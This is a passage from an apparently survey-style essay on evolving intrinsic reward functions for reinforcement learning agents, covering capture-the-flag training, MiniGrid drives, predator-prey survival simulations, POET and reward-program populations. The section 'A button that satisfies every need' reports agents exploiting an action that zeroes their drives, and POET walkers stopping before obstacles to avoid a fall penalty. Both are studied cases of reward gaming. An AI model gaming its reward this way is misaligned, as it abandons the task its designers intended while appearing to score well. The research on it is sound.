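In earlier work that combined evolution with learning, Ackley and Littman (1991) gave each agent two inherited neural networks. One chose actions, and the other evaluated how good the agent's situation was. During the agent's life, these evaluations served as rewards for training the first network. Populations that both evolved and learned did better than those that did only one. But the evolved evaluation network estimated how promising a situation was, which other agents learn to do from their rewards, so the experiment did not separate inherited goals from knowledge of how to reach them.

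Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, returned to the task with food and water and evolved small programs that computed the reward. When the programs used the same information as the exhaustive search, which was whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, evolution found a better reward function because it wasn't limited to a coarse grid of values. Adding the agent's two position coordinates slowed the search for about ten generations but then led to a slightly better result. Adding two or four inputs that were random numbers slowed progress relatively little.

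So selection can pick the relevant inputs from a list that includes useless ones, though the test was small, with at most four distractions on a 36-square grid. According to *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010), searching for a reward should help when agents face a variety of environments, when those environments change, and when lives are short. In all three cases, an agent has little time to work out for itself what leads to fitness.

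### Capture the flag

The best-known large demonstration is DeepMind's *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018), which trained agents to play capture the flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to steal each other's flag and carry it home. Each agent takes 4,500 actions in a five-minute game, and all that ultimately matters is which team wins. Agents that learned only from wins and losses made no progress.

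Each of the 30 agents in the population had its own internal reward, with a separate weight for each of 13 events, such as picking up the flag or tagging an opponent. Reinforcement learning trained the agents on these rewards. The outer loop regularly compared pairs of agents, and if one was clearly more likely to win, it copied that agent's network, reward weights and learning settings to the other. It then occasionally raised or lowered one of the copied reward weights by 20%.

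After about 450,000 games, a pair of these agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of experienced human players. Agents trained with the game's standard points levelled off below strong human players. That comparison overstates the benefit of the evolved rewards, because the best agents also had a more sophisticated network. A practice version of the game without opponents, on which none of these agents had trained, allows a fairer comparison. Agents from a population that used the standard points collected 14 flags per match, and otherwise similar agents with evolved rewards collected 23. Agents with both evolved rewards and the more sophisticated network collected 37.

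The weights also changed as the agents improved. Early on, picking up the opponents' flag had a high weight. That weight later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for losing a flag both doubled. The agents also began to defend their base more. This makes sense, since an agent that can't yet find the flag has little use for defence.

However, evolution could adjust only the size of each reward. Jaderberg and colleagues chose the events and decided which were good and which were bad, and a change of 20% never turns a positive number into a negative one. Selection could therefore make the penalty for being tagged larger or smaller, but couldn't turn it into a reward. The copies also inherited the winner's skills along with its rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how well the final rewards would train a new agent from scratch.

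### Rewards that change with age

In capture the flag, the change in the rewards was a by-product of selection during training. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, evolved such changes deliberately. Agents received three rewards on top of the task reward: one for having any effect on the world (agency), one for reaching unfamiliar states (novelty) and one for being close to the goal (reactivity). These stand for what motivates newborns, older infants and adolescents, respectively. A genome of 15 numbers set the weight of each reward at five points in training.

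Four evolutionary algorithms searched for the best schedule on each of two small puzzles, in which an agent has to find a key and unlock a door. The table gives the average score over ten training runs with the winning schedule.

| Schedule | Door puzzle | Corridor puzzle |
|---|---:|---:|
| Task reward only | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| Evolved with CMA-ES | 0.714 | 0.902 |
| Evolved with xNES | 0.672 | 0.755 |
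| Evolved with DE | 0.730 | 0.266 |
| Evolved with L-SHADE | 0.744 | 0.266 |
| Agency, then novelty, then reactivity | 0 | 0 |
| All three equal throughout | 0 | 0 |

The gains on the door puzzle are small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.1. On the corridor puzzle, three of the four evolved schedules did worse than no schedule. The search probably favoured schedules that were lucky with one random seed, because it trained each candidate only once, always with that seed. The two schedules that scored 0.266 failed completely in seven of the ten runs. The best score on this puzzle appeared in the first, random generation and never improved, so there was hardly any evolution.

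Agents given plausible motives by hand did much worse than agents given none. This may be because the extra rewards arrive at every step, while reaching the goal ends the episode, so an agent can collect more reward by delaying success. Evolution avoided the worst combinations. All the schedules it produced began with novelty, and none followed the order found in human development. But the experiments used only two puzzles and hand-made stand-ins for human motives, so they are weak evidence about why children develop as they do.

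### Four innate drives

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) tested more carefully whether the results of such a search carry over to new situations. The agents lived in MiniGrid, a set of simple worlds with rooms, keys and doors, and had four needs: to see a new view, pick something up, put something down, and open or close a door or box. These generic events exist in many tasks and are not specific to any one solution.

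Each need $h_k$ is a number between 0 and 1 that starts every episode at 0.5. At each step it grows by a refill rate $g_k$, and falls by an amount $s_k$ (the relief) if the matching event occurs. The agent's total drive and its intrinsic reward are

$$V(h)=\sum_k w_k h_k^2,\qquad r_t=V(h_t)-V(h_{t+1}),$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of need $k$. A fall in the drive is rewarding and a rise is unpleasant, as with hunger. Four needs with a weight, a relief and a refill rate each make a genome of 12 numbers.

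In the reward that CMA-ES eventually selected, the need to pick something up has a weight of 0.632 and never grows back. The first pickup in an episode reduces this need from 0.5 to 0, which gives a reward of $0.632\times0.5^2\approx0.16$, and later pickups give no reward. Putting something down and operating a door work the same way. Only the need for new views grows back, over about 258 steps. Each reward is the difference between two values of the drive $V$, so the rewards for an episode add up to the starting drive minus the final drive. An agent can therefore receive at most the starting drive, about 0.64, in an episode.

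CMA-ES and a random search each tested 120 candidates, training every candidate three times on each of two tasks. Including a second round of tests for the six finalists, the two searches took 1,560 training runs of about two million steps each. Fitness was the average success rate throughout training, which rewards learning quickly as well as learning well.

Metoyer then trained new agents with the selected rewards, 20 for each combination of reward and task. In one task, which was not used in the search, the agent must find a key in a side room, open a locked door elsewhere and pick up an object behind it. The novelty bonus in the table rewards only new views. The last row shows a reward with three needs that Metoyer had designed by hand for an earlier study.

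| Added to the task reward | Training task 1 | Training task 2 | New task | Agents that solved the new task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| Drives from random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| Drives from CMA-ES | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| Hand-designed needs | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

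The drives selected by CMA-ES transferred to a new task. Agents with only the task reward almost never succeeded on it, while agents with these drives succeeded in nearly half of their attempts, averaged over training. Metoyer had publicly registered the main comparisons before the search began, which makes this stronger evidence than most of the earlier results. But the result comes from a single new task, which, like the training tasks, requires an agent to pick up a key and open a door.

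The hand-designed reward did better on the new task because it contained more information. On that task it counted only picking up a key and opening the locked door, and its needs grew back after being met. Metoyer suggests that the evolved need to operate a door may have been used up on the first ordinary door, so the agent had no drive to open the locked one, but did not test this. On the second training task, where the hand-designed reward had to use generic events, it scored 0.073 against 0.349 for the evolved drives. A person who knows which events matter can design a better reward than the search finds, but otherwise the search can be better at setting the strengths of the drives.

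### Luck in the search

Metoyer had predicted that the drives from CMA-ES would do better than those from random search on both training tasks, but the two methods did about equally well. The CMA-ES drives did better on the new task, but the comparison used only one selected reward from each method, so it can't establish which method is better.

CMA-ES had looked clearly better during the search. Its three finalists scored 0.707, 0.692 and 0.676, while those from random search scored 0.610, 0.584 and 0.510. With ten new training runs per task, the CMA-ES finalists fell to between 0.497 and 0.596, and the random search finalists rose to between 0.619 and 0.632. The fall is expected after choosing the best of many noisy scores, each based on three runs per task. That selection effect doesn't explain the rise, which may be due to the different random seeds in the second round.

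The problem may also have been easier than it sounds for a search over 12 numbers. Metoyer's data suggest that four yes-or-no choices mattered most: a positive weight on picking things up, a positive weight on operating doors, and no refilling of either need. A random candidate has a one in 16 chance of getting all four right, so 120 random candidates should include seven or eight good ones.

Selection can favour a trait by accident, and the need to put things down may be an example. It has the largest weight in the reward from CMA-ES, 0.966. Among all 240 candidates, those with a positive weight on this need had an average fitness of 0.296, against 0.201 for the rest. Among the random candidates alone, those with a positive weight did worse, averaging 0.105 against 0.171. CMA-ES draws its later candidates close to its early winners, so a trait the winners happened to have becomes common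 among good candidates whether or not it helps. The need to put things down might help, since an agent that can hold only one object has to put the key down before picking up anything else, but its large weight is not evidence that it does.

### A button that satisfies every need

Metoyer's last experiment added an action that had not existed during the search. It set all the needs to zero without penalty, like a drug that makes an animal feel fed. Taking this action on the first step gave the full reward of 0.64, so Metoyer predicted that learning would collapse.

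On the first training task, new agents with the CMA-ES drives had an average fitness of 0.829 without the button and 0.136 with it, a drop of more than 80% in the measure used to select those drives. All 20 solved the task without the button, but only 4 did with it. The agents with the button also did worse than agents with no intrinsic reward, which averaged 0.286, although that figure came from a different set of runs. Yet their intrinsic reward was slightly higher with the button, rising from 0.592 to 0.637 per episode, close to the maximum.

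Late in training, the agents pressed the button on only about 8% of steps, less often than if they had chosen among the seven actions at random. But three of the four needs never grew back after a press, so a single press left the agents with no intrinsic reason to touch a key or a door. Most of their behaviour stayed close to random.

Metoyer had found the same failure in an earlier study with a reward designed by hand, so evolution didn't cause this weakness. The experiment shows that selection didn't remove it either. It couldn't have, because there was no reset button during selection, so no candidate lost fitness by pressing one. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the environments used for selection. That would probably help against a reset button, but agents in a richer world may find shortcuts that nobody foresaw.

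### Learning the reward by gradient

Selection across lifetimes isn't the only way to find a good reward function. Metoyer describes several methods that use gradients instead, including two by Zeyu Zheng and colleagues. In the first, from 2018, a set of parameters $\eta$ determines the intrinsic reward, and the agent's policy has weights $\theta$. One step of ordinary learning from the combined task and intrinsic reward changes the weights to

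$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\,g(\theta,\eta),$$

where $g$ is the estimated policy gradient and $\alpha$ the learning rate. The new policy earns a task return of $J(\theta')$. Since $\theta'$ depends on $\eta$, the chain rule gives the effect of the reward parameters on the task return:

$$\nabla_\eta J(\theta')=\Big(\frac{\partial\theta'}{\partial\eta}\Big)^{\!\mathsf T}\nabla_{\theta'}J(\theta').$$

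The method raises the reward for opening doors if a slightly larger reward would have moved the policy towards actions that succeed at the task. It adjusts every parameter after each update, within one lifetime. Metoyer's search, by contrast, had to complete six training runs, or about 12 million steps, to calculate one candidate's fitness score.

The gradient method needs more information than selection does. It must be able to trace how a change in the reward alters the learning step, and it needs some task reward to start with. In the version of the boxes experiment with no food for the first 10,000 steps, the task return would be zero whatever the agent did, so there would be no gradient towards opening boxes. Selection can still favour opening boxes because it compares complete lifetimes. A later method by Zheng and colleagues narrows this difference by learning an intrinsic reward over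 many lifetimes. The learned rewards also worked for other kinds of agents and when the rules of the environment changed, a broader range of transfer than Metoyer tested.

The optimal-reward framework works with any kind of search. Exhaustive search found the reward for opening boxes, random search found useful intrinsic rewards in MiniGrid, and gradient methods can train a whole network of reward parameters. Evolution is most attractive when fitness arrives late or the learning process has no usable gradient. A richer set of possible rewards may matter more than a better search. Ferran Alet and colleagues (2020) searched a space of programs for curiosity algorithms and found two that equalled or beat published ones in very different domains. Their search had far more freedom than one that adjusts four weights on a fixed list of events, although people still chose the programs' building blocks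 and the tasks used to select among them.

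## Which motivations evolve when survival is the only test?

The searches for good rewards described so far chose each new generation by counting meals, wins or solved puzzles. A simulation can leave out that step. Each agent has a store of energy, which it fills by eating and drains by moving and staying alive. It dies if the store runs out, and it can have a child if the store is full enough. Agents with useful inherited traits leave more descendants (a higher $w$ in the Price equation), so those traits spread.

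An early example was Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. It contained short programs that copied themselves in a computer's memory and competed for space and processor time. Ray gave them no score to improve, but they still evolved. Some became parasites that used their neighbours' copying instructions instead of carrying their own. Such systems remain unusual. *Genesis* (2026), which describes a platform for studying them, notes that virtually every evolutionary algorithm relies on a fitness function.

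### Food and movement

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, used such a world to evolve reward functions. About 140 circular agents move around a flat, walled area and eat food that reappears in random places. Each item adds 1 unit of energy. An agent uses 0.002 to 0.003 units per step, so a meal lasts it a few hundred steps. Its chance of dying rises with age and hunger, and its chance of having a child rises with its energy. The parent gives the child 40% of its energy and slightly altered copies of two numbers, $w_{\text{food}}$ and $w_{\text{act}}$, which set the child's reward at each step:

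$$r=w_{\text{food}}\,n+0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\,|a|.$$

Here $n$ is the number of items eaten and $|a|$ is the force the agent uses to move. The child inherits none of its parent's skills. Its neural network starts with random weights and learns from this reward.

Both reward weights started close to zero. After about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, the food weight was positive in all five runs, and usually above 4. A liking for food had evolved under rules that cover only energy, birth and death. The movement weight became slightly negative in three runs, which saves energy, but strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that enjoying movement helps newborns, which have not eaten yet and so have no other reward to learn from. But it also makes experienced adults waste energy, and an agent cannot change its reward weights as it grows up.

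The agents' motivations evolved little when food was easy to find. In a smaller world with the same supply of food, agents lived for about 120,000 steps on average instead of 6,000. Their food weights rarely became large, and their movement weights showed no clear trend. An agent that comes across food wherever it goes gains few extra descendants from a large food weight, so the covariance between the food weight and $w$ is small.

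Selection also left some strange preferences in place. When the researchers added a second food with a fifth of the energy, some agents evolved to like it and others to dislike it. When they added a poison that reduced energy, agents in most runs evolved a positive reward for eating it. These agents had a larger reward for normal food, which was apparently enough to keep them alive. A motivation can therefore last through hundreds of generations even if it harms the agents that have it, provided it doesn't reduce their number of descendants too much.

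### Fear of predators, and attraction to them

An agent that a predator has eaten cannot learn from the experience, so a fear of predators has to come from somewhere else. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, tested whether it would evolve. They added a second species that eats the first and gains 60% of its victim's energy. As before, children inherit reward weights but not learned behaviour. The reward for both species is

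$$r=w_{\text{eat}}\,n+0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\frac{|f|}{F}+0.1\,w_{\text{prey}}\,s_{\text{prey}}+0.1\,w_{\text{pred}}\,s_{\text{pred}},$$

where $n$ is the number of food items or prey eaten and $|f|/F$ is the force of movement as a share of the maximum. The last two terms depend on how close the nearest visible prey and predator are, from 0 for out of range to 1 for touching. For example, a prey animal with $w_{\text{pred}}=-20$ loses 1 point per step while a predator is at a closeness of 0.5. The researchers treat such a negative weight as fear. A positive $w_{\text{prey}}$ in a prey animal makes the company of its own kind rewarding.

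Each of the five simulation runs lasted 10.24 million steps and produced 473 to 501 generations of prey and 47 to 59 of predators. Both species evolved to like eating, and the prey also evolved to like moving. In three runs, most of the prey feared predators. In the other two, most were attracted to predators and strongly attracted to one another.

Kanagawa and Doya suggest that prey attracted to predators survived because living in groups protected them well enough to make individual avoidance unnecessary. They examined one run in which the prey split into two lineages after about 5 million steps. One was mostly attracted to predators and lived in larger groups. The other feared predators, spent more time alone and turned away more sharply when a predator came close. The two coexisted for millions of steps before the fearful lineage became more numerous, between 8 and 9 million steps. Both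 ways of life can evidently last a long time, but the run is weaker evidence that grouping protected the bolder prey. Protection from grouping also doesn't explain why these prey evolved an attraction to predators rather than indifference.

Predators with wider mouths, which can catch prey from more angles, made both fear and grouping stronger. But these predators' average reward from eating became negative. The paper suggests that a weak appetite prevents overhunting, and in one run with wide mouths the predators did become greedy and died out after the number of prey collapsed. But one predator's restraint leaves more prey for its greedier neighbours, which would then have more children. Alternatively, a predator with a wide mouth may catch prey just by running into them. Appetite would then make little difference to its number of descendants, as was the case for the well-fed agents in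 the earlier study.

Extra food for the prey led to more predators and fewer prey, and most of the prey were then attracted to predators. However, extinctions were so common with the extra food that Kanagawa and Doya could use only 5 of 13 runs. The motivations they report come only from the runs that avoided extinction, and may differ from those that evolved in the other eight.

### Pitfalls

The researchers replaced the predators with stationary pitfalls to find out whether any danger would produce fear. Each fall took away 10 units of energy, a large loss for an agent that needs 20 to 30 to reproduce. In all five runs they reported, agents evolved a positive reward for being near a pitfall. In two more runs, the agents went extinct. Food tended to pile up around the pitfalls, so going near them was a risky but good way to find food. Many agents died close by, although some survived three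 or four falls.

Kanagawa and Doya conclude that predators produce fear because they hunt, kill and multiply. This is plausible, but the pitfalls used for comparison stayed still, were less deadly and had food around them, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

The choice of reward terms may have mattered too. The reward had a single weight for closeness to a pitfall, so an agent could not inherit both a liking for the food at the edge and a dislike of falling in. A fall reduced an agent's energy but carried no other penalty. If agents had been able to feel pain, they might have learned to feed at the edge without falling.

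### Rewards that change from mother to child

In these simulations, the reward weights change at random, and birth and death determine which changes spread. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025), each mother's experience instead alters the rewards her children inherit. The simulated creatures, called Ents, eat plants, mate by touching and share one neural network that keeps learning. Their reward is a weighted sum of seven things, including food eaten (starting weight 0.3), children produced (1), coins collected (0.3) and pain (−1). Bailey set the starting weights by hand, and all except the one for pain can change.

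An Ent also inherits a record of how much reward of each kind to expect by a given age. When it becomes a mother, the algorithm compares this record with the reward the Ent has collected. If coins have brought more than expected, the child inherits a slightly higher weight on coins and a slightly higher expectation. If they have brought less, both numbers fall. Children therefore come to value whatever their mothers did a lot of, useful or not. But an Ent has to stay alive and well fed to become a mother, so one that neglects food for coins has less influence on the next generation.

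The coins are deliberately worthless, and collecting them takes time away from eating and mating. When rewards and behaviour were fixed, a constant supply of 50 or more coins every 10 seconds always wiped out the population. Bailey then started with 10 coins and steadily raised the supply to well over 100. The table shows how many populations survived.

| What could change | Slower rise in coins | Faster rise in coins |
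|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour, through learning | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour and rewards | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Behaviour, rewards and bodily traits | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Learning with fixed rewards only delayed the collapse, because the Ents still learned to pursue coins. When the rewards could also change, the weight on coins fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 in the surviving populations, while the weights on food and children hardly changed. These Ents still picked up nearby coins but no longer gave up food or mating for them.

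Letting bodily traits evolve too had mixed effects. With the slower rise, the Ents became smaller, shorter-lived and so numerous that they could collect nearly all the coins and still survive. With the faster rise, every population died out. Bailey suggests that some of the new bodies were harmful, and that the populations shrank before their rewards could adjust.

The rewards also depended on the coins' effects. When coins supplied energy and made reproduction more likely, the reward weight on coins rose to the maximum of 1 and the weight on ordinary food fell. When coins were mildly poisonous, their weight fell to about 0.01, and 9 of 12 populations survived. A stronger poison, whose supply also rose faster, killed all 12. In another test, Ents that had never seen coins started with a coin weight near zero. It stayed there when coins were worthless but rose to the maximum when they were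 beneficial.

Bailey judged success by whether the population still existed at the end, without specifying what the weights should be. This test played no part in choosing which Ents reproduced. The test is coarse, because survival shows only that the rewards were good enough. Bailey argues that we can't tell from the weights what a population's rewards are for. A strong reward for eating might help mainly by starving a rival species that competes for space, so an observer who saw only the reward would misunderstand why it helped.

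Bailey's experiment is better evidence that populations can revise their motivations than that they can acquire them from nothing, because the Ents started with preferences for food and children. Kanagawa and Doya's agents started with almost no preferences.

### Letting learning do the work of selection

Evolution needs many lifetimes to find rewards that lead to descendants. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, propose to skip this search by rewarding agents for reproductive success directly. At each step, a living agent $i$ receives

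$$r_t^i=\sum_{j\ \text{alive at}\ t+1}k(g^i,g^j),$$

where $k$ is the share of genes that agents $i$ and $j$ have in common. An agent with two living siblings that each share half its genes, in a world of otherwise unrelated agents, receives $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac12=2$. When it dies, at time $T$, it receives a final reward for the copies of its genes that will exist afterwards:

$$\sum_{t=T}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,t-T}\sum_{j\ \text{alive at}\ t}k(g^i,g^j).$$

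If the two siblings lived forever and $\gamma$ were 0.9, this would be 10. The algorithm can't wait for the actual outcome, so it estimates the final reward from the future rewards it predicts for the surviving relatives.

The experiment used a grid world where agents gather food, attack their neighbours and reproduce. Five families each started with one agent. The agents first learned to survive and to attack everyone. As they got better at finding food, their families grew, and violence between relatives increased until the agents learned to recognise and spare their kin. Later, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill them and take their food. Average lifespan fell but the population grew. This makes sense because an agent's reward depends on how many copies of its genes exist, and continues after its death.

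Abrantes and colleagues also trained agents with CMA-ES, using family size as fitness. Their own method produced larger populations, and families trained with it consistently drove the CMA-ES families to extinction when the two shared a world. But they point out that CMA-ES was not designed for a task in which the other agents keep learning.

The method requires a complete record of every agent's genes and a way to predict how an agent's family will fare after it dies. The researchers acknowledge that such a reward has to come from outside the agent and is possible only in a simulation. They also left out most of evolution. The genes did not mutate, and although they showed which agents were related, they did not determine how an agent behaved. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes similar rewards, including one for changes in the amount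 of shared genetic material, but its experiments were still being planned.

Another drawback of this approach, for anyone hoping to evolve new motivations, is that its agents have only one goal, which is to make more copies of their genes. They seek food or safety only as a means to that goal, and do not acquire hunger or fear as lasting motivations. The optimal-reward framework also predicts that a learner with limited time may do better with less direct rewards. The experiment with the four stages of behaviour used a denser version of the reward.

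### What would favour curiosity?

None of these populations evolved anything that clearly resembles curiosity. They could hardly have done so, because the researchers chose which sensations could be rewarding and did not include novelty or surprise. *Habitats* (2026) relaxes this restriction by evolving whole programs that compute the reward and can remember earlier events in an episode. But the programs can still use only the information that each environment provides.

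Adding more possible rewards would not be enough for curiosity to evolve, because curiosity spreads only where it leads to more descendants. The closest thing to it in Kanagawa and Doya's worlds was a reward for movement. In one version of the 2024 simulation, the weight on this reward became mostly negative in all five runs, even though the food moved to a different corner each time the agents had eaten 1,000 items. Moving is not the same as exploring, but these worlds contain little to explore. Each is a flat area with a few kinds of object, and an agent that can find food and avoid danger has almost nothing left to learn.

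Making the world harsher is difficult too, because populations can die out. When Kanagawa and Doya doubled the energy cost of staying alive, 90% of populations went extinct within about a million steps. When they doubled the cost of movement, all of them did. They therefore adjusted the world to milder settings in which its inhabitants could survive, even though they wrote no fitness function.

Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, proposes experiments on which features of an environment would keep curious agents from wasting their lives. Many forms of curiosity have a weakness that Belikov calls "camping on a toy". For example, an agent rewarded for the information it gains from each observation could throw a die for ever, because every throw has an unpredictable result. In Belikov's proposed world, predators would have to catch prey to replace the energy they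 use. If an agent intends the action $a$, what it does is

$$a_{\text{effective}}=m(e)\,a+\sigma(e)\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise. As its energy $e$ falls, $m$ shrinks and $\sigma$ grows, so its actions become weaker and more erratic. Eating brings no reward. But an agent rewarded for having control over its surroundings would lose that control as it became hungry, and so would have a reason to stop playing and hunt.

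Belikov would compare this world with one in which energy has no effect on actions. Belikov would also compare prey that flee with food that stays still, since an agent might chase prey just because moving things are interesting. The measurements would include the time spent on toys and the energy level at which an agent starts to hunt. The agenda, from September 2026, reports no results. Nothing would evolve in these experiments, because people would design the intrinsic rewards. But the experiments could help identify worlds in which curious agents manage to feed themselves, which are the only worlds where selection could favour curiosity.

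### Does evolution explain agency?

Hamidi and Deacon (2026) argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that even a successful simulation of this kind would not fully explain where goals come from. They regard an agent's goals as borrowed if an engineer wrote its reward. Adding a reward for curiosity doesn't help, because an engineer wrote that too. Rewards could instead be derived from bodily needs, such as keeping energy or temperature within safe limits, but then the limits need explaining, and the usual explanation is evolution. Evolution requires things that already maintain and copy themselves, so it cannot explain where the first of them came from.

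Hamidi and Deacon look for the answer in thermodynamics. A candle flame maintains its orderly shape only by burning the wax it depends on, whereas a living thing uses energy to preserve the conditions for its own existence. Deacon's theory of autogenesis describes how such self-preservation might begin with two chemical processes. In one, molecules speed up each other's production, and in the other, molecules assemble into a container. Each process would soon stop on its own, but if the first also makes the container's building blocks, the container keeps the reacting molecules together and the reactions repair the container. The result can succeed or fail at persisting without anyone having set that goal, which Hamidi and Deacon regard as a minimal form of agency. They do not claim that it is enough to explain human agency, or that they have shown how such a process could arise in a brain.

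The argument does apply to the simulations. Kanagawa and Doya's prey do not have to maintain their own bodies. Their energy is a number, and a line of code removes them when it falls below zero. The programmers supplied the ability to reproduce, and only the reward weights had to evolve.

The evolved motivations still have real effects. In three of the five runs, the prey evolved a fear of predators that nobody had designed, and this fear changed what they learned to do. People also inherit hunger and fear from a process they did not start, and few would say this makes these motivations any less their own. Hamidi and Deacon make a good case that selection cannot explain the origin of agency, but an engineer can build in survival and reproduction from the start and still use selection to find out which motivations result.

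## Can an evolving population keep producing new goals?

In the survival simulations, evolution could change how much weight agents gave to rewards for food, movement or company, but it could not add new kinds of reward. Once selection had found weights that worked, a longer run would mostly have produced more agents with the same few goals. An evolving population can keep producing new goals only if some process keeps adding new kinds of reward.

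### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer who watches a system's outputs and tries to predict later ones. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's expected error in predicting output number $T$ after seeing only the first $t$ outputs. The outputs are novel if, for every $t$ and every later $T$, there is a still later $T'$ with

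$$\ell(t,T')>\ell(t,T).$$

They are learnable if, whenever $t<t'<T$,

$$\ell(t',T)<\ell(t,T).$$

The system is open-ended for an observer if its outputs would keep getting harder to predict once the observer stopped learning, but the observer would get better at predicting any given output by continuing to watch.

A television showing random static is not open-ended, because once viewers have learned that every dot is random, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching to channels with unrelated kinds of static, viewers keep being surprised, but the earlier channels don't help them predict the next one, so the outputs are not learnable.

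A search with a fixed goal usually fails the test of novelty, even if it runs for longer. A search for a fast walker may produce many different gaits at first, but then it settles on one and refines it. By then, someone who has seen the first thousand generations can predict the next thousand quite well.

The definition also allows a system to be open-ended for a limited time. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, an agent that trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks. It kept acquiring new abilities for about a month before novelty began to level off.

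### Obstacle courses that evolve with their walkers

One way to keep a search from settling is to change the problem as the solutions improve. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) did this by evolving obstacle courses together with the simulated two-legged robots that had to cross them. A small neural network controls each robot, which earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. A robot solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points. Each course also has a genome, a short list of numbers that sets its stump height, gap width, steps and ground roughness.

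POET starts with flat ground and one random network. Once a walker scores 200 on its course, POET can make mutated copies of the course and test the walker on them. It discards copies on which the walker scores below 50, because they are too hard, or above 300, because they are too easy. It gives priority to the remaining courses that differ most from earlier ones, and retires the oldest course when there are too many.

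Meanwhile, each walker trains on its own course with an evolution strategy. POET also regularly tests every walker on the other courses. If one does better than the walker already training on a course, a copy of it replaces that walker.

In one run of POET, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle in a crouch. A copy of it was moved to a new course with small stumps, where it stumbled until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then transferred this upright walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349. The original walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training. Walking upright was better even on flat ground, but training there alone had not led the original walker to discover it.

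### Courses that direct training could not solve

Wang and colleagues took three courses that POET had created and solved, one with wide gaps, one with rough ground and one with high stumps. They trained new walkers directly on each course, five times per course, with the evolution strategy POET uses. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far short of the 230 needed to count as solving a course. The walkers learned to move forward and then stop in front of the obstacles, which avoided the penalty for falling.

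The researchers also tried a curriculum that started on flat ground and raised the obstacles step by step towards the target. Given as much training as POET had used, it often solved the easier targets but not the harder ones. In POET, about half of the attempts to replace a course's resident walker with one from another course succeeded. When the researchers switched these transfers off, POET solved none of the hardest class of courses.

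The comparison favours POET, because all the targets came from courses that it had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance, so another method might still do better on one particular course. But the experiment is stronger evidence for stepping stones than the skull picture from Picbreeder, because here direct methods still failed after a fair amount of training.

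POET's courses could not keep getting harder forever, because each obstacle had a maximum size. *Enhanced POET* (2020) therefore generated terrain with small neural networks that could grow more complex as they evolved. It counted a course as new if the existing walkers ranked in an unusual order on it. For example, a walker that holds one leg high wastes energy on flat ground but may come first among tall stumps.

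The researchers measured progress by counting the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for all the walkers so far, and that the system later solved. With the original POET, this count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. With the enhanced version, it was still rising after 60,000, which took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. The researchers still expect it to level off eventually, because this walker can physically cross only a limited range of ground.

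All the walkers also had the same reward, for moving forward efficiently, so although POET kept producing new problems, it didn't produce new goals. Wang and colleagues left the evolution of a separate reward for each course to future work.

### A population of reward programs

*Habitats*, a Google DeepMind paper from November 2026, keeps the world fixed and evolves the rewards. It uses a simple card table and three simulated machines: a cart with a pole, a one-legged hopper and a running robot called Cheetah. Each member of the population pairs a reward program with a policy trained on it. Training does not use the usual task rewards for these environments.

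In each generation, the system tests every policy under every reward. If $F_{ij}$ is the score of policy $i$ under reward $j$, pair $i$ survives only if

$$F_{ii}=\max_k F_{ki}\quad\text{and}\quad F_{ii}>F_{\text{random},i}.$$

To survive, a policy must be the best in the population at its own goal, and better than random actions. If a policy trained to jump covers more ground than one trained to run, the running policy and its goal die out. The rule therefore keeps a goal only if a policy can learn it in the time allowed and no other policy is already better at it.

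Language models then produce new goals. One, the Planner, reads the table of scores and a report on the population's diversity. For each new reward, it chooses zero to three surviving rewards as parents and describes what to try next. Another, the Mutator, turns the description into code. A new policy trains on that reward from scratch, while the surviving policies stay unchanged.

To measure diversity, the researchers rescale the scores under each reward to the range 0 to 1 and treat each policy's row of scores as a vector. The distance between two policies is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. For example, policies with scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a distance of 1, while those with (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) have a distance of 0.2. The table gives the average distance in the final population over three runs. "No Planner" means that the Mutator varied surviving rewards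 without the Planner's advice, and "no parents" means that it wrote each reward independently.

| Environment | *Habitats* | No Planner | No parents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Card table | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Cart and pole | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Hopper | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Cheetah | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

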